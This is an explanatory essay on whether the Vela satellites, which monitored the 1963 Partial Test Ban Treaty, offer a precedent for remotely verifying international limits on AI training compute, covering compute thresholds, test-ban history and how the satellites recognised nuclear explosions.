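# The Vela satellites as a precedent for monitoring AI training compute

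## What a treaty on AI training would have to check

The United States launched the Vela satellites from 1963 onward to detect nuclear explosions in space and in the atmosphere. They helped to police the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls them, in effect, the first satellites used to verify a treaty. Because they observed from space, they worked without the Soviet Union having to admit inspectors or hand over documents.

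Some researchers, and many employees of AI companies, now want governments to be able to limit the training of the most powerful AI systems by international agreement. No such agreement exists. Whether satellites and other distant sensors could be used to monitor compliance, as they were for the test ban, depends on what the agreement would limit, and therefore on what training is.

### Training and the computation it takes

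An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word or word fragment (a "token") with the real one, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this for trillions of tokens. Later stages use other material, such as problems with checkable answers, but follow much the same cycle. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a company with many millions of users may use as much in total for inference as for training.

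Researchers count the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, for example one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six FLOP per parameter per token: two to produce the guess and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

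The H100, introduced by the American company Nvidia in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Real runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one H100 would need almost 800 years to finish the job, while 10,000 of them, wired together so that they can constantly exchange their adjustments, would need 29 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would use up to about 7 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 6,000 American homes, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

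Newer chips are faster, and sites mix several kinds, so analysts convert everything to H100-equivalents. A site with 4,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, has 10,000 H100-equivalents. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors a training run. If negotiators set it at 10²⁵ FLOP (an illustrative figure; actual proposals vary), a monitor would look for any use of chips that adds up to about 290,000 H100-days.

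A treaty would limit the arithmetic used in training because nobody can observe a model's capabilities from outside a building, or test them before the model exists. This holds even though the worry is about those capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. The other ingredients of a model are also hard to watch. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that people can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, says in the same interview that Nvidia designs something like 90 percent of the world's AI chips, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90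 percent of those.

Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event, because it requires chips, power and coordination and can produce evidence before the model is complete. Daley also argues that a compute threshold will not work forever. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a run below the threshold could eventually produce the model that the threshold was meant to prevent. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing for longer at inference, without a new training run. Daley therefore regards a compute limit as a limit on a warning indicator, and evidence that the indicator tracks capability less closely would not by itself show that anyone had cheated.

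### What it means to verify

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists many claims that one party might want to check about another's AI, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a model and the amount of computing resources. Most of these leave no trace outside a data center. Computing resources might, since they take up space, consume electricity and give off heat.

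*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on two violations, unauthorized training runs (such as those above a FLOP threshold) and unauthorized data centers. It sorts ten detection methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. Some need little or none, some need its permission, and some need rules about the chips themselves.

The methods that need little or no cooperation are called national technical means, which are satellites and other sensors that a state runs itself. The phrase is newer than Vela. It appeared in the American-Soviet missile agreements of 1972, where, according to The Space Review, it was a euphemism for intelligence systems that neither government discussed in public. Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's systems. An on-site inspection, by contrast, needs the inspected state's consent, because foreign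 or international inspectors visit a place inside that state.

Nuclear verification has two traditions, which writers on AI often confuse. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, two specialists in nuclear weapons policy, distinguish them in *Trust, but P(verify)* (September 2026). In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether anyone within a state is diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian power programs in quantities that matter for a bomb. In the second, arms control verification, states agree on limits and each judges whether the other's observed behavior fits them. Panda and McKeon place limits on nuclear testing in this second tradition, and they note that its methods range from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote sensing.

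Vela served the second kind, from a distance. It looked for an act that the parties had promised not to commit, rather than keeping track of anyone's plutonium. A compute limit could use either approach. An inspectorate that counted chips at registered data centers and checked what they were doing would resemble the IAEA. Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI are usually thinking of that model when they discuss the use of compute within a state. An American satellite looking for a forbidden training run in China, or a Chinese one looking for a run in Texas, would resemble Vela.

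### How the comparison with nuclear verification began

The most detailed early comparison is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) by Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University. It reviewed the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Soviet (later American-Russian) limits on missiles and bombers, and the test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under those systems. Weaker earlier systems did fail, including the IAEA's. Until the 1990s it concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret facilities, some of them next to buildings that inspectors visited.

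Baker was cautiously optimistic about verifying a treaty on AI training. The study's main proposal is to build mechanisms into chips, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and have inspectors check that these are present and intact. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent) would be no greater than those states had already managed in the nuclear case. In Baker's view, the most important preparations were inspection methods that protect private data and an early, incomplete system that governments could strengthen quickly once they had the will.

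Unlike monitoring by Vela, the AI proposal depends on on-site inspections. Baker describes the test bans as treaties that states verified mostly with long-distance sensors. Enriching uranium scatters particles that instruments can detect at some distance from the plant, but Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. The study also notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what software a machine was running. AI would be easier to monitor in one respect, because there are far fewer makers of advanced chips than sources of uranium.

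Later work has kept satellites in a minor role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides verification into confirming that declared uses are what the operator claims and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether at known data centers or hidden sites. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, which include security features on the chips, devices attached to them, whistleblowers and national intelligence. It lists satellite images only among the less robust supplements.

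Most writers argue from nuclear verification in general and rarely mention the Vela satellites. When they do mention Vela, they mean Project Vela, the research program of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). According to DARPA's *Vela*, a page in the agency's official history, the program developed sensors for explosions in space, in the upper atmosphere and under water. The Institute for Progress, in a 2026 report on automated AI research, recommends that DARPA follow that precedent and build working prototypes of AI verification technology. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, draws the same lesson. Both argue for funding research, and the devices they want developed would mostly sit inside data centers. The Institute separately recommends that American intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign compute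 without the other side's help, using satellite imagery, infrared sensing, intercepted signals, informants and records of chip sales. This is closer to what the Vela satellites did, but the Institute does not mention Vela there.

The usual analogy between nuclear weapons and AI explains why Vela has been neglected. *If you can't trust then verify* makes the case that both technologies depend on a single scarce resource, fissile material for weapons and chips for AI, and that whoever tracks the resource can control most of the danger. That argument supports keeping records of the resource. Vela is a precedent for detecting a forbidden act by its physical traces, so it needs to be tested separately.

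### Four questions for a distant sensor

A government that relies on a sensor outside the other side's borders needs to know whether something happened, what it was, who did it, and whether the finding came soon enough to act on. Nuclear tests and training runs differ in all four respects.

An atmospheric nuclear explosion is sudden and extremely bright, so a sensor can detect it only by looking at the right moment. A training run lasts a few weeks and has no comparable moment. The building that houses it was already using a great deal of electricity and may look the same from above before and after the run. The length of the run does help, since a satellite that misses the site on Monday can photograph it on Thursday.

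Analysts who notice a large, busy data center still have to work out what it is doing. Daley points out that the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programs. The form of the rule matters here as much as the sensor. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, however small, so analysts only had to distinguish a bomb from natural or permitted events that produce similar signals, such as lightning. A compute threshold would permit training up to a certain amount of computation and forbid it beyond that. In this respect, a closer match is the later Threshold Test Ban Treaty, an American-Soviet agreement that banned explosions above a set release of energy. Its monitors had to estimate the size of an explosion, and monitors of a training limit would likewise have to estimate the amount of computation,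 adding it up over weeks and perhaps across several sites.

A data center stands on some state's territory, which seems to make responsibility easier to assign than for a flash over an empty ocean, such as the possible nuclear test in 1979, for which the evidence is mixed. But the location may not show who is responsible for a training run, because a foreign customer may be renting the machines. A developer may also split one run among several companies or countries so that no single site looks large enough to break the rule. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a secret cluster, and better images would do little to solve it.

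The nuclear precedent is least reassuring on timing. The IAEA typically spaces its inspections one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. Baker reports criticism that even this is too slow for modern enrichment plants. The 10²⁵ FLOP run in the example above takes 29 days. A cheater could use more chips to finish sooner, or fewer to make the site easier to hide. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take about three days, ignoring the efficiency lost at larger scale, but the site would be very hard to hide. With 1,000, it would take more than nine months, but the chips would draw less than a megawatt and few analysts would find the site suspicious. A system that detects the run only after it ends provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning", because the model is by then a file that its owner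 can copy and move to other machines.

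## How the Vela satellites came to police the 1963 test ban

The diplomats who began negotiating a test ban in Geneva in 1958 wanted to end every kind of nuclear test. They discussed verifying the ban through an international network of monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union, the United States and many other countries. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a narrower ban without that network, and each monitored the others with its own instruments. Vela, which had begun as research for the international network, was used to monitor the new treaty.

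### From Geneva to Project Vela

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from explosions in the open air had made nuclear testing a political problem. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did so too. That summer a Conference of Experts, with scientists from both sides, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could check such a promise. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, list the methods that the experts studied: collecting radioactive debris from the air, recording sound waves in the atmosphere, recording shock waves in the ground, and picking up the electromagnetic pulse that an explosion gives off. The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions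 down to five. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

The report was encouraging enough for President Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt to American tests. Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and all three governments stopped testing that autumn, relying only on each other's word. The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American-Soviet bargaining, also dates the collapse to September 1961. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023), an article from the laboratory that built the satellites' electronics, dates it to September 1962, but both sides had been testing for a year by then.

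The experts had recommended no control measures for explosions in space. By September 1958, Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the ban at the Livermore weapons laboratory, was already calling "interplanetary" tests a loophole. A state could send a bomb far from the earth on one rocket and the measuring instruments on another. In *Letter From Herter to Killian*, Christian Herter, a senior State Department official who soon became secretary of state, asked Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, to convene specialists. Herter wanted to know whether such tests would be useful to either side and how leaving high-altitude detection out of an agreement would affect American security.

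Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, chaired the resulting panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, although Sandia Lab News credits the panel to the National Academy of Sciences. Its first report, in March 1959, dealt with explosions from 100,000 kilometers to 300 million kilometers away, the latter being twice the distance to the sun. The panel's recommendations, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959), included developing instruments in the laboratory and measuring the natural radiation in space in more detail, so that scientists could estimate how often it would be mistaken for a bomb's. In May, Panofsky added in *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian* (1959) that ground stations could detect a small unshielded bomb at 100,000 kilometers, by its light and by the glow of the upper atmosphere when the bomb's X-rays struck it. A second panel, under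 the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, called for a research program in seismology, the study of waves in the ground.

In April 1959 Killian and senior defense and atomic energy officials agreed that the Pentagon should carry out both sets of recommendations. On 2 September the secretary of defense gave the job to ARPA, which divided Project Vela into three parts:

- Vela Uniform, for detecting underground tests;
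- Vela Sierra, for detecting tests in space from the ground;
- Vela Hotel, for detecting tests in space from satellites.

The work started slowly. ARPA awarded no contracts for Sierra or Hotel until September 1960, and critics in Congress complained about the pace. The Pentagon was an awkward place to run the project because many of its officials doubted that a test ban was wise, yet they had to find out whether one could be enforced.

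According to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*, the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA met on 15 December 1960 to start a joint satellite program. The Air Force took charge of the spacecraft and launches, and the Commission's laboratories supplied the instruments. Los Alamos designed the detectors, and Sandia designed the electronics that processed their signals. In 1961 and 1962 the Commission tested early detectors on other satellites.

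At this stage American officials still expected satellites to form part of an international system. A panel under James Fisk described that system to President Kennedy's disarmament adviser in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* (1961). The American proposal had 170 control posts, 21 of them on Soviet soil, and the panel estimated that the ground network would cost about $1.8 billion and the satellites $234 million. The Soviet delegate in Geneva had said in 1959 that his government would be willing to launch satellites for the same purpose. The panel also assessed what the United States could do alone, and found "essentially no capability" to detect an explosion above an altitude of 30 to 50 kilometers.

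### The treaty came before the satellites

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. The United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites on 16 October, so none was in orbit when the three governments committed themselves.

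The first pair of Vela satellites, launched in 1963, carried X-ray, gamma-ray and neutron detectors to catch explosions in space. Sandia Lab News describes their main purpose as finding out whether satellites could do this at all. Popular accounts tend to get the satellites' purpose wrong, and DARPA's official history wrongly states that they carried sensors for explosions in the atmosphere and went up three days after the treaty was signed. The second and third pairs, launched in July 1964 and July 1965, had the same task as the first. The fourth pair, launched on 28 April 1967, was the first to face the earth and carry optical sensors that could recognize an explosion deep in the atmosphere. Two more pairs followed in 1969 and 1970, and the Air Force switched off the last satellite in September 1984.

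The CIA's copy of the *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963) contains the text of the treaty, which the Senate clerk read on 6 September. The treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It also prohibits explosions in "any other environment", which in practice means underground, if they spread radioactive debris outside the territory of the state responsible. None of its five articles provides for inspections, monitoring posts or an international organization. Any party may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

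### What monitored the atmosphere until 1967

For the first three and a half years of the treaty, the United States relied on the Atomic Energy Detection System, an older network of stations surrounding the Soviet Union and its allies. Pressure gauges recorded the low-frequency sound wave that a large explosion sends through the air, seismographs recorded the shock in the ground, and radio receivers picked up the electromagnetic pulse. These signals could reveal an explosion and its rough location, but aircraft had to find the drifting cloud and collect radioactive particles from it to establish that the explosion was nuclear. According to Fisk's panel, this method might fail for explosions more than 10 kilometers up.

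The best account of how well the system worked comes from a top secret annex that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, sent to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in August 1963. Gilpatric's *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1963) gives the system a 60 to 90 percent probability of detecting and identifying a five-kiloton explosion below 10 kilometers over the Soviet Union or China. In the least favorable remote areas, the explosion had to reach 200 to 500 kilotons for the same odds. Even with the improvements planned for the following year, a test at some altitudes over the far Southern Hemisphere might need to exceed a megaton (1,000 kilotons) for analysts to identify it confidently.

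Gilpatric warned against treating such figures as sharp limits. If analysts would identify a test of a given size three times out of four, a government would still have a one-in-four chance of getting away with it. To raise that chance to three in four, it would have to test a substantially smaller bomb. Gilpatric thought that whether a three-in-four risk of exposure would deter a government was a separate judgment, which depended on how much it stood to gain or lose.

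The system also had help from intelligence sources, which Fisk's panel credited with alerting the network to the place and time of Soviet test preparations over the previous twelve years. The panel pointed out that a ban would make this harder, because a government testing in secret would hide preparations that it would otherwise leave in view. Tests far from Soviet territory would be harder to hide in one respect, because Soviet internal security could not protect a naval expedition to a distant ocean.

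The United States still needed the older network in practice. China, which had refused to sign the treaty, exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, exactly a year after the first Vela launch. Four Vela satellites were then in orbit, but none had the optical sensors needed to detect an explosion in the atmosphere.

### Did Vela Hotel make the treaty possible?

Tony Tether, a former director of DARPA, told Defense Media Network in *DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure* that the United States joined the treaty "only because of Vela Hotel". He put the signing in April 1963, but it took place in August. A bigger problem with his account is that the Vela Hotel satellites had not yet been launched by then, and their sensors could not have monitored the atmosphere anyway.

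Gilpatric's annex, written while the Senate was considering the treaty, gave satellites a modest role. This weakens the reply Tether could make, that the prospect of satellites was enough. "No decision has been made with respect to satellites," Gilpatric wrote, and he left their possible contribution out of the table of detection capabilities. The launch planned for the autumn would provide information needed to design an operational system. Gilpatric expected such a system, "if found to be necessary", to force a cheater to test much smaller bombs or to test much farther away.

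American diplomacy before 1963 also counts against Tether. Eisenhower first offered a ban limited to the atmosphere, up to 50 kilometers, in April 1959, several months before ARPA had the Vela assignment. The United States proposed versions of the limited ban again in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev turned them down and changed course only in the late spring of 1963. Burr and Montford attribute the change to secret correspondence among the leaders, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. The United States was therefore willing to sign an atmospheric ban before Vela began, and the decisive change in 1963 was Khrushchev's.

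The records do support a weaker claim, that the existing network was least useful in space and that opponents of a test ban knew it. In March 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd wrote that the United States could not detect tests in outer space "of any size", in a letter reprinted in the FAS Newsletter's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) issue. When Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, testified to the Senate in August, he could counter this objection. Time's *Defense* reported his announcement that twin Vela satellites would be launched within two months, with detectors for unshielded explosions up to 200 million miles away. He conceded that the Soviet Union might be able to test undetected at 20 million miles or more, but said that such a test would take years to prepare and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars per successful experiment.

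The promise of Vela probably made it easier to include outer space in the ban and to defend that choice in the Senate, but it was one of several arguments, some of which had nothing to do with sensors. Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the Senate two reasons to expect Soviet compliance, according to the Congressional Record (1963). Violations were "highly subject to detection", so a quick breach would badly damage Moscow's standing in world opinion, and the Soviet government had already accepted a worse quarrel with China for the sake of the treaty. He then said the Senate should also ask whether American interests would be safe if the Soviet Union did cheat.

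The treaty influenced the satellite program to some extent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty, supported it on conditions that included better national monitoring. The administration's response included Gilpatric's list of possible improvements, among them satellites. Because the treaty had no monitoring system of its own, the government had a reason to keep launching satellites.

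### Three inspections or seven

Underground tests were difficult to identify from the start. An underground explosion may release no debris, and the waves it sends through the ground resemble those of an earthquake. In 1961 Fisk's panel reported that no known method could identify a nuclear test from seismic signals alone. Seismologists could only rule out some events by recognizing them as earthquakes. Each remaining event was a possible test, and someone would have to inspect the site.

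The American negotiators made this problem seem worse than it was. After studying American underground tests from late 1958, government scientists announced in January 1959 that monitors relying on seismographs alone would mistake far more earthquakes for explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called the new data a diversion, and its scientists were right to object to the numbers. The Air Force office that produced them had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

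Vela Uniform helped to correct it. At congressional hearings in March 1963, which the FAS Newsletter summarized, scientists from the program testified that Soviet earthquakes of a given strength were two or three times rarer than they had expected. They could also identify more of these earthquakes, because they had reduced background noise by placing instruments in deep wells or combining many of them in arrays. This made the first movement of the ground easier to read, which helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. Better depth estimates also helped, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can set off a bomb.

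Each year the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0, which is roughly equivalent to an explosion of two or three kilotons. According to figures given at the hearings, seismologists outside the country could definitely identify 20 of them as earthquakes, would have some evidence that another 75 were earthquakes, and could say nothing useful about the remaining 75.

The United States first wanted about 20 on-site inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the doubtful events. When there were fewer doubtful events to explain, it lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and then to seven in February 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three in August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in spies, then offered two or three at the end of 1962. Jerome Wiesner, in *Memorandum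 From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, told Kennedy that the two sides had reached "a complete impasse". The administration had considered five or six inspections, but Wiesner saw no sign that Khrushchev would accept that many.

If the Soviet Union had held five secret tests in a year, adding five events to the 75 that seismologists could not explain, and inspectors had chosen their destinations at random, seven visits would have given them about a 38 percent chance of reaching at least one test site. Three visits would have given them about 18 percent. Inspectors would have chosen better than at random, since intelligence reports and geography would have ruled out many of the events (an earthquake under deep water, for example, was unlikely to be a bomb). But they could still have missed the evidence after reaching the right area, because the area to search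 might cover 200 to 500 square kilometers. Fisk's panel thought that a persistent team might find the evidence but could not estimate the odds.

No calculation of this kind could settle the dispute. Daley observes that each government chose its number, three or seven, by judging how much doubt it could accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. The two governments had also not agreed on inspection procedures, so agreeing on five would not have produced a treaty by itself.

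### A ban fitted to the instruments

The governments ended five years of argument about inspectors by leaving underground tests, the source of the dispute, out of the ban. In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs had objected to a comprehensive ban without adequate on-site verification. The following month, just after the three governments had opened their talks in Moscow, the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) pointed out that this requirement was "no longer applicable" to a treaty that permitted underground tests.

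The scope of the ban thus roughly followed what each side could detect from outside the other's territory. But the treaty covered outer space before the United States had a working detection system there, and it covered oceans where a test of several hundred kilotons might have escaped identification. Officials accepted those gaps because a secret test in such places would be expensive and difficult. The treaty allowed underground tests partly because they were hard to detect from outside, but also because they caused little fallout, which was what most of the public cared about, and because the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs wanted to go on testing somewhere.

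This solution made the treaty a much weaker limit on the arms race. Both governments moved their tests underground, where testing became routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty thus made it easier for them to develop new weapons. A limit on AI training based on the same principle would cover only what distant sensors can detect reliably, perhaps data centers above a certain size. Developers would then have a reason to spread their work over smaller sites, just as the weapons laboratories had a reason to test underground.

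Better seismology eventually made a wider ban practical. DARPA says it oversaw a worldwide network of standardized seismographs in the 1960s and 1970s and paid for research in other countries. An international Group of Scientific Experts then spent two decades developing and testing methods that, as Daley notes, negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Its monitoring network combines seismic stations with others that record sound in the oceans, sound in the atmosphere and radioactive particles, and the treaty also allows on-site inspections. The network includes no satellites, which have remained national instruments. The United States now carries Vela's successors on its GPS satellites, among others.

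By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, monitors could detect a test above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. The argument in Washington continued. Senate Republicans had blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and George W. Bush had campaigned against it as impossible to verify or enforce. The treaty is still not in force because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations are already operating, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

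## How a satellite recognised a nuclear explosion

A nuclear explosion gives off X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. In space nothing stops them, so a satellite can detect them directly. In the lower atmosphere the air absorbs them and turns their energy into heat, a blast wave, visible light and radio waves, so a satellite has to detect the light or radio waves instead. The Vela satellites carried radiation detectors, designed by Los Alamos National Laboratory, for explosions in space and, from the fourth pair onward, optical and radio sensors for explosions in the atmosphere. The laboratory's *Cosmic custodians* (2022) describes today's American satellites as working in more or less the same way.

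### Explosions in space

A bomb that explodes in space releases most of its energy as a flash of X-rays. *Some Contributions of the Vela Satellite Program in Space Research* (Axtell and Potter, 1965), an Air Force report, describes the detectors on the third pair of satellites. The X-ray detector was a small box of plastic plates thinly coated with cesium iodide, which glows faintly when an X-ray strikes it. A light-sensitive tube converted the glow into an electrical pulse, and beryllium foil over the plates blocked sunlight but let X-rays through. Gamma rays would mostly have passed through such a thin coating, so the gamma-ray detector used a solid cylinder of cesium iodide an inch long. The neutron detector was a set of tubes of helium-3 gas inside eight pounds of polyethylene. The plastic slowed the neutrons, and the gas then captured them and produced a pulse.

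Charged particles from the sun could set off the same instruments. To reduce false alarms, the engineers placed X-ray detectors at several corners of each satellite. The flash from an explosion within range would reach at least four of them at once, whereas a stray particle would strike only one, so the electronics checked for simultaneous signals. Other instruments counted electrons and protons so that analysts could subtract their effect from the X-ray and gamma-ray readings. Analysts needed these counts because the satellites kept crossing the boundary of the earth's magnetic field, where the number of particles changes sharply.

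X-rays alone were weak evidence of a bomb, since solar flares also produce them. Bonnell and Klebesadel (1996) explain in *A Brief History of the Discovery of Cosmic Gamma-Ray Bursts* that gamma rays arriving with the X-rays would confirm a nuclear explosion, and neutrons would confirm it further. A state might hide the X-ray flash by exploding its bomb behind a thick shield or on the far side of the moon, but the explosion would also throw out a fast-growing cloud of radioactive debris, too large to hide completely. The designers therefore set the gamma-ray detectors to respond to the delayed radiation from this cloud as well. According to Sandia Lab News, the fourth pair of satellites was the first that could detect shielded explosions and those behind the moon.

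The satellites flew in pairs on opposite sides of the earth so that the planet could not hide an explosion from both. One rocket carried each pair. The first satellite fired its motor about 19 hours after launch to enter a circular orbit. The second stayed on a long elliptical path and fired its motor about 37 hours later, when the two were far apart.

The early pairs orbited at about 60,000 miles (roughly 100,000 kilometers). *Detection of Nuclear Explosions from Satellites and Space Physics Research* (Conner, 1977) gives about 70,000 miles for the program as a whole. At that height one satellite has about 47 percent of the earth's surface in view, and the earth blocks less than a thousandth of the sky. A photographic satellite a few hundred kilometers up has only 2 or 3 percent of the surface in view, and would miss most events that last a second. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military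 Rockets and Missiles*, the high orbit also kept the detectors clear of the Van Allen belts, zones of trapped particles around the earth. The designers could accept this distance because a nuclear explosion is extremely bright and they did not need a picture of it.

### The double flash

The optical sensors on the later satellites were bhangmeters, which record how the brightness of a flash changes over time. American scientists had developed them during US atmospheric tests. An atmospheric nuclear explosion produces two peaks of light with a dimmer interval between them, and analysts looked for this pattern. *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979), a short review from Los Alamos, explains the pattern using a 19-kiloton test in Nevada on 1 May 1952.

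Within a millionth of a second, the explosion heats the bomb's materials to about ten million degrees. They emit X-rays, which the air absorbs within a few meters. This air reaches about a million degrees and several thousand times normal pressure, and as it expands it drives a shock wave outward. The front of the shock wave is a thin shell of highly compressed air.

The shell glows intensely but blocks visible light from the fireball inside. Its total light output depends on its area and its brightness per square meter. At first the area grows faster than the brightness falls, so the output rises. After about 300 microseconds (millionths of a second), cooling reduces the brightness faster than the shell expands, and the output starts to fall.

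At about 12 milliseconds the shell has cooled so much that it hardly glows. It is also becoming transparent, and light from the hotter interior starts to escape. DeWitt (1955), in *A Compilation of Spectroscopic Observations of Air Around Atomic Bomb Explosions*, gives one reason the interior stays hidden until then. The shock turns some of the air into nitrogen dioxide, on the order of 100 tons for a 20-kiloton bomb, and this gas absorbs most visible light. As the air clears, the brightness rises to a second peak at about 130 milliseconds, when the visible surface is at least as hot as the sun's. The fireball then cools and fades.

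| Stage of the 19-kiloton test | Time after detonation | Width of the fireball | Where the light comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peak | about 0.3 milliseconds | about 50 meters | the glowing shock front |
| Minimum | 12 milliseconds | 200 meters | the fading shock front and a little of the interior |
| Second peak | about 130 milliseconds | about 355 meters | the hot interior |

The second peak of the flash lasted about 100 times as long as the first and contained about 99 percent of the light energy. The two peaks look alike on graphs that have a logarithmic time scale, as most do. Together, the peaks accounted for about a quarter of the bomb's yield, the total energy it released.

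The pattern hardly depends on how the bomb is built, because the fireball is almost entirely air by the time most of the light escapes. At the minimum of the Nevada test, the fireball was 200 meters across. That volume normally holds more than 4,000 tonnes of air, while the bomb weighed no more than a few tonnes. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, add that the minimum and the peaks come at the same times whether the energy comes from fission, as in the first atomic bombs, or fusion, as in hydrogen bombs. The design still has some effect on the light. Modelers may need to know it to reproduce how fast the first peak rises, and DeWitt reports that iron and other metals from the bomb absorb particular colors late in the flash. But a bhangmeter measures only total brightness, and the main features of its record result from the behavior of hot air.

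The double flash was very useful for monitoring a treaty because a state could move its test or make the bomb smaller, but could not redesign the bomb to remove it. A data center's heat has no comparable link to the kind of computation inside it.

### Estimating the yield

Analysts also estimated the yield from the time of the minimum. A larger bomb drives a stronger shock, which has to travel farther before it cools enough to become transparent, so the minimum comes later. Timing is a more convenient measure than brightness because cloud and distance dim a flash but barely change the interval between its parts.

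DeWitt sets out a simple theory of the shock, based on work by the British physicist G. I. Taylor. If *E* is the energy of the explosion, *R* the radius of the shock and *t* the time since detonation, then

*R* is proportional to *E*^(1/5) × *t*^(2/5),

and the temperature at the shock front is proportional to *E*/*R*³. Suppose the front becomes transparent at a fixed temperature. A bomb with eight times the energy then reaches that temperature at twice the radius, and the first formula shows that it also takes twice as long. The time to the minimum would therefore grow with the cube root of the yield.

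The theory leaves out the movement of radiation through the fireball and the chemistry of the heated air, both of which affect when the shock front becomes transparent. Analysts instead fitted a curve to measurements from earlier tests. A common approximation makes the time grow with the square root of the yield. With the Nevada test as the reference point,

yield ≈ 19 kilotons × (time to minimum ÷ 12 milliseconds)².

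A minimum at 6 milliseconds would indicate a little under 5 kilotons, and one at 24 milliseconds would indicate 76. The cube-root theory would give only 2.4 kilotons for the 6-millisecond minimum, half as much. Measurements from earlier tests were therefore essential for estimating yield accurately, and the United States had them because it had exploded many bombs in the atmosphere and measured them with its own instruments.

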